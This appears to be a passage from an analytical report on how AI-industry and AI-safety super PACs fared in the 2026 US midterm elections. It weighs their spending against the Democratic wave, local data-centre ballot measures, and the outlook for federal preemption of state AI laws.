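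A smaller share of Leading the Future's money than of Fairshake's went to losing candidates. It spent at most about $7 million on Graham, Flint, Buckhout and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his Illinois primary in March. That was less than a fifth of the $37.6 million it had spent by early December, though there may be other losses that analysts have not highlighted. The share would rise to about 40% if the $8.2 million campaign against Alex Bores were counted as a failure because the man who beat him held similar views on AI. Leading the Future avoided a record like Fairshake's mostly by staying out of close races, so it had little money at risk in November.

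### How the other AI groups did

Several other AI groups did better, though their results depended heavily on which party they had backed. The table uses Gage's guide and, for Alliance for a Better Future, White's list of results.

| Group | What it did | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported three Republicans in competitive seats | All three lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Supported four Republicans for the Senate | All four lost |
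| Public First | Backed four Democrats | All four won |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans | One won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that shares much of Leading the Future's outlook, spent about $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine, and smaller sums in Iowa and Kansas. Its Kansas ad was unusual because it openly promoted AI. It warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology "for their benefit". The ad supported Senator Roger Marshall, who lost to a Democrat in a state that had long seemed unwinnable for the party.

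Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. Its four winning Democrats included Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, who unseated the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans in Colorado. Four of its Republicans lost, including Carlos De La Cruz in Texas and Rhett Marques, who ran against Figures in Alabama. About 60% of its spending supported candidates who lost, a larger share than Fairshake's. This spending included more than $13 million for Bores, as well as support for De La Cruz, Marques and Scott Singer in Florida.

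Public First can probably afford this, because Anthropic had given the group's nonprofit arm $40 million by the election, according to Gage. That is twice the gift Anthropic announced in February.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had perfect records. Gage counts their combined record as 11 for 11, but Husted is on both lists, so the two groups had ten different targets. It is also hard to credit them with Husted's defeat, because Tomorrow Together had announced $2.5 million for Ohio and Kansas combined, and crypto groups spent about 26 times as much in Ohio alone.

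The North Carolina race was more even. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, slightly more than Leading the Future had spent to get her nominated. But her opponent, Don Davis, was a Democratic incumbent in an excellent year for his party.

### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. The morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, which would be by some measures their best result since Watergate. Republicans across the country therefore lost for reasons unrelated to super PACs, and an AI group's record depended largely on how many Republicans it had supported.

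Public First's results are the clearest evidence of this. Its Democrats won and nearly all its Republicans lost, although the network supported both for the same purpose. If voters had been rewarding candidates for being tough on AI, both groups should have done well. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Singer. The sample is small, and neither network chose its candidates at random, but party explains these results much better than AI policy does.

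The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the one result the wave cannot explain. The race was too close to call the morning after the election, so even a modest campaign might have changed the outcome. But this is only one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

Fairshake also lost three of its four competitive general election races, which makes it harder to blame Leading the Future's losses on AI as an issue. If Fairshake's strategy worked in 2024 because voters ignored crypto, and they still mostly ignored it in 2026, the strategy should have kept working. The simplest explanation is that both super PACs supported Republicans in close races in a year when Republicans were losing them. This would also explain why both did better in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete. Of Leading the Future's first 26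 candidates, 25 won their primaries.

But the two industries' results are not independent. By October, crypto and AI super PACs had both put money into 24 races, more than $72.8 million in total, according to White's *Tech Influence Watch*. Brown beat a candidate whom crypto groups had supported, but he also campaigned against data centers and had help from two groups that wanted stricter AI rules. Anger at technology companies may have hurt Fairshake even among voters who had no opinion about crypto. White thinks November confirmed a backlash against tech spending that the spring primaries had only hinted at. The general election results can't show whether White is right, though, because a Democratic wave would also have produced Brown's victory.

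Fairshake's losses don't weaken the explanations for Leading the Future's earlier troubles. Crypto's donors kept giving Fairshake money, enough for it to spend $154.5 million. Before the general election, Leading the Future had already lost Greg Brockman's second $25 million, faced well-funded opponents and largely withdrawn from close races. The wave can explain Graham's loss, but it doesn't explain why the PAC entered so few races like hers.

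Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic wave. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Hashim thinks that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI was probably related to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

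In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. That is a high share for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections, and it supports the view that AI mattered. But the question combined AI with data centers, and voters can call several issues major factors and still vote for the party they always support.

Campaigns believed that talking about AI would help them. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions, and the ads are evidence only of its role in the campaign.

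The local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted on data centers directly and without party labels. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Places that held these votes probably had more organized opposition than others, but a result this lopsided is hard to dismiss. It also suggests that Leading the Future chose a bad time to become associated with data centers. The measures don't show that voters cared as much about preemption, the PAC's main concern.

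### Federal preemption after the election

By early December 2026, Leading the Future had not achieved its central goal, a federal law to override state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) still described a patchwork of state rules. She argued that the midterms would not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Leading the Future has failed to win federal preemption of state AI laws, the result that matters most to its donors, but that failure may not be final. Fairshake took about two years to get its first major law, and Leading the Future was only 15 months old in November 2026. However, the next Congress looks less favorable to preemption than the last one, which had already failed to pass it.

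Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027. His starting point is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He thinks the final version will be tougher, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and will override fewer state laws. He also thinks more radical measures are possible, such as strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

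Part of his argument is that, with 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He also expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after the PACs' poor results, and some Republicans to be more willing to defy President Trump after a defeat that many of them blame on him.

Trump might veto a bill, and even Hashim's most optimistic totals fall well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump wanted a federal framework that overrode state laws. Hashim thinks Trump might now accept a stronger bill because he hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition, but Hashim admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

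Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Two days after this prediction, Irwin and colleagues, including Hashim, warned that the party had won with many kinds of candidates and had little consensus on AI. They expected the pressure to deliver results before 2028 to divide the party.

Smith thinks the midterms could bring tougher oversight. This needs less agreement than a new law, because congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. The PAC's donors would also dislike it, since executives may have to testify under oath even if no bill passes.

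Politicians in both parties concluded that they should act soon. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. As a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, she naturally reads the results as support for such a law. Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, writes that his party lost ground on AI safety and wants it to put Trump's AI accord into law. The accord is apparently the voluntary safety agreement that Brockman had signed for OpenAI that autumn.

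Some form of preemption could still pass. Democrats will need Republican votes and Trump's signature, and a single national standard is an obvious concession they could offer. But the companies would probably have to accept much heavier obligations than those they hoped to avoid in 2025 through the ten-year ban on state AI rules.

Leading the Future will also have allies in the new Congress, including Democrats such as Torres and Moskowitz, who will be in the majority. Its spending in both parties could help it here, because a few Democrats could help weaken a bill before it reaches the floor, while a Republican ally in a safe seat is less useful now that his party has lost control of the committees. The allies' votes on preemption will be a better test of the PAC's influence than whether they won their elections.

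### What the groups plan for 2028

Leading the Future, Public First and Guardrails Alliance all sounded ready to continue. Leading the Future said after the election that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Gage quotes this from Politico, along with Brad Carson of Public First, who said, "We showed our might." Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic."

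Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan. That would pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. Fairshake had only somewhat more cash after the 2024 election, but its donors had already committed another $73 million. Leading the Future has announced no comparable commitments, so it will need new money from Andreessen Horowitz or someone else before it can credibly threaten many members of the next Congress.
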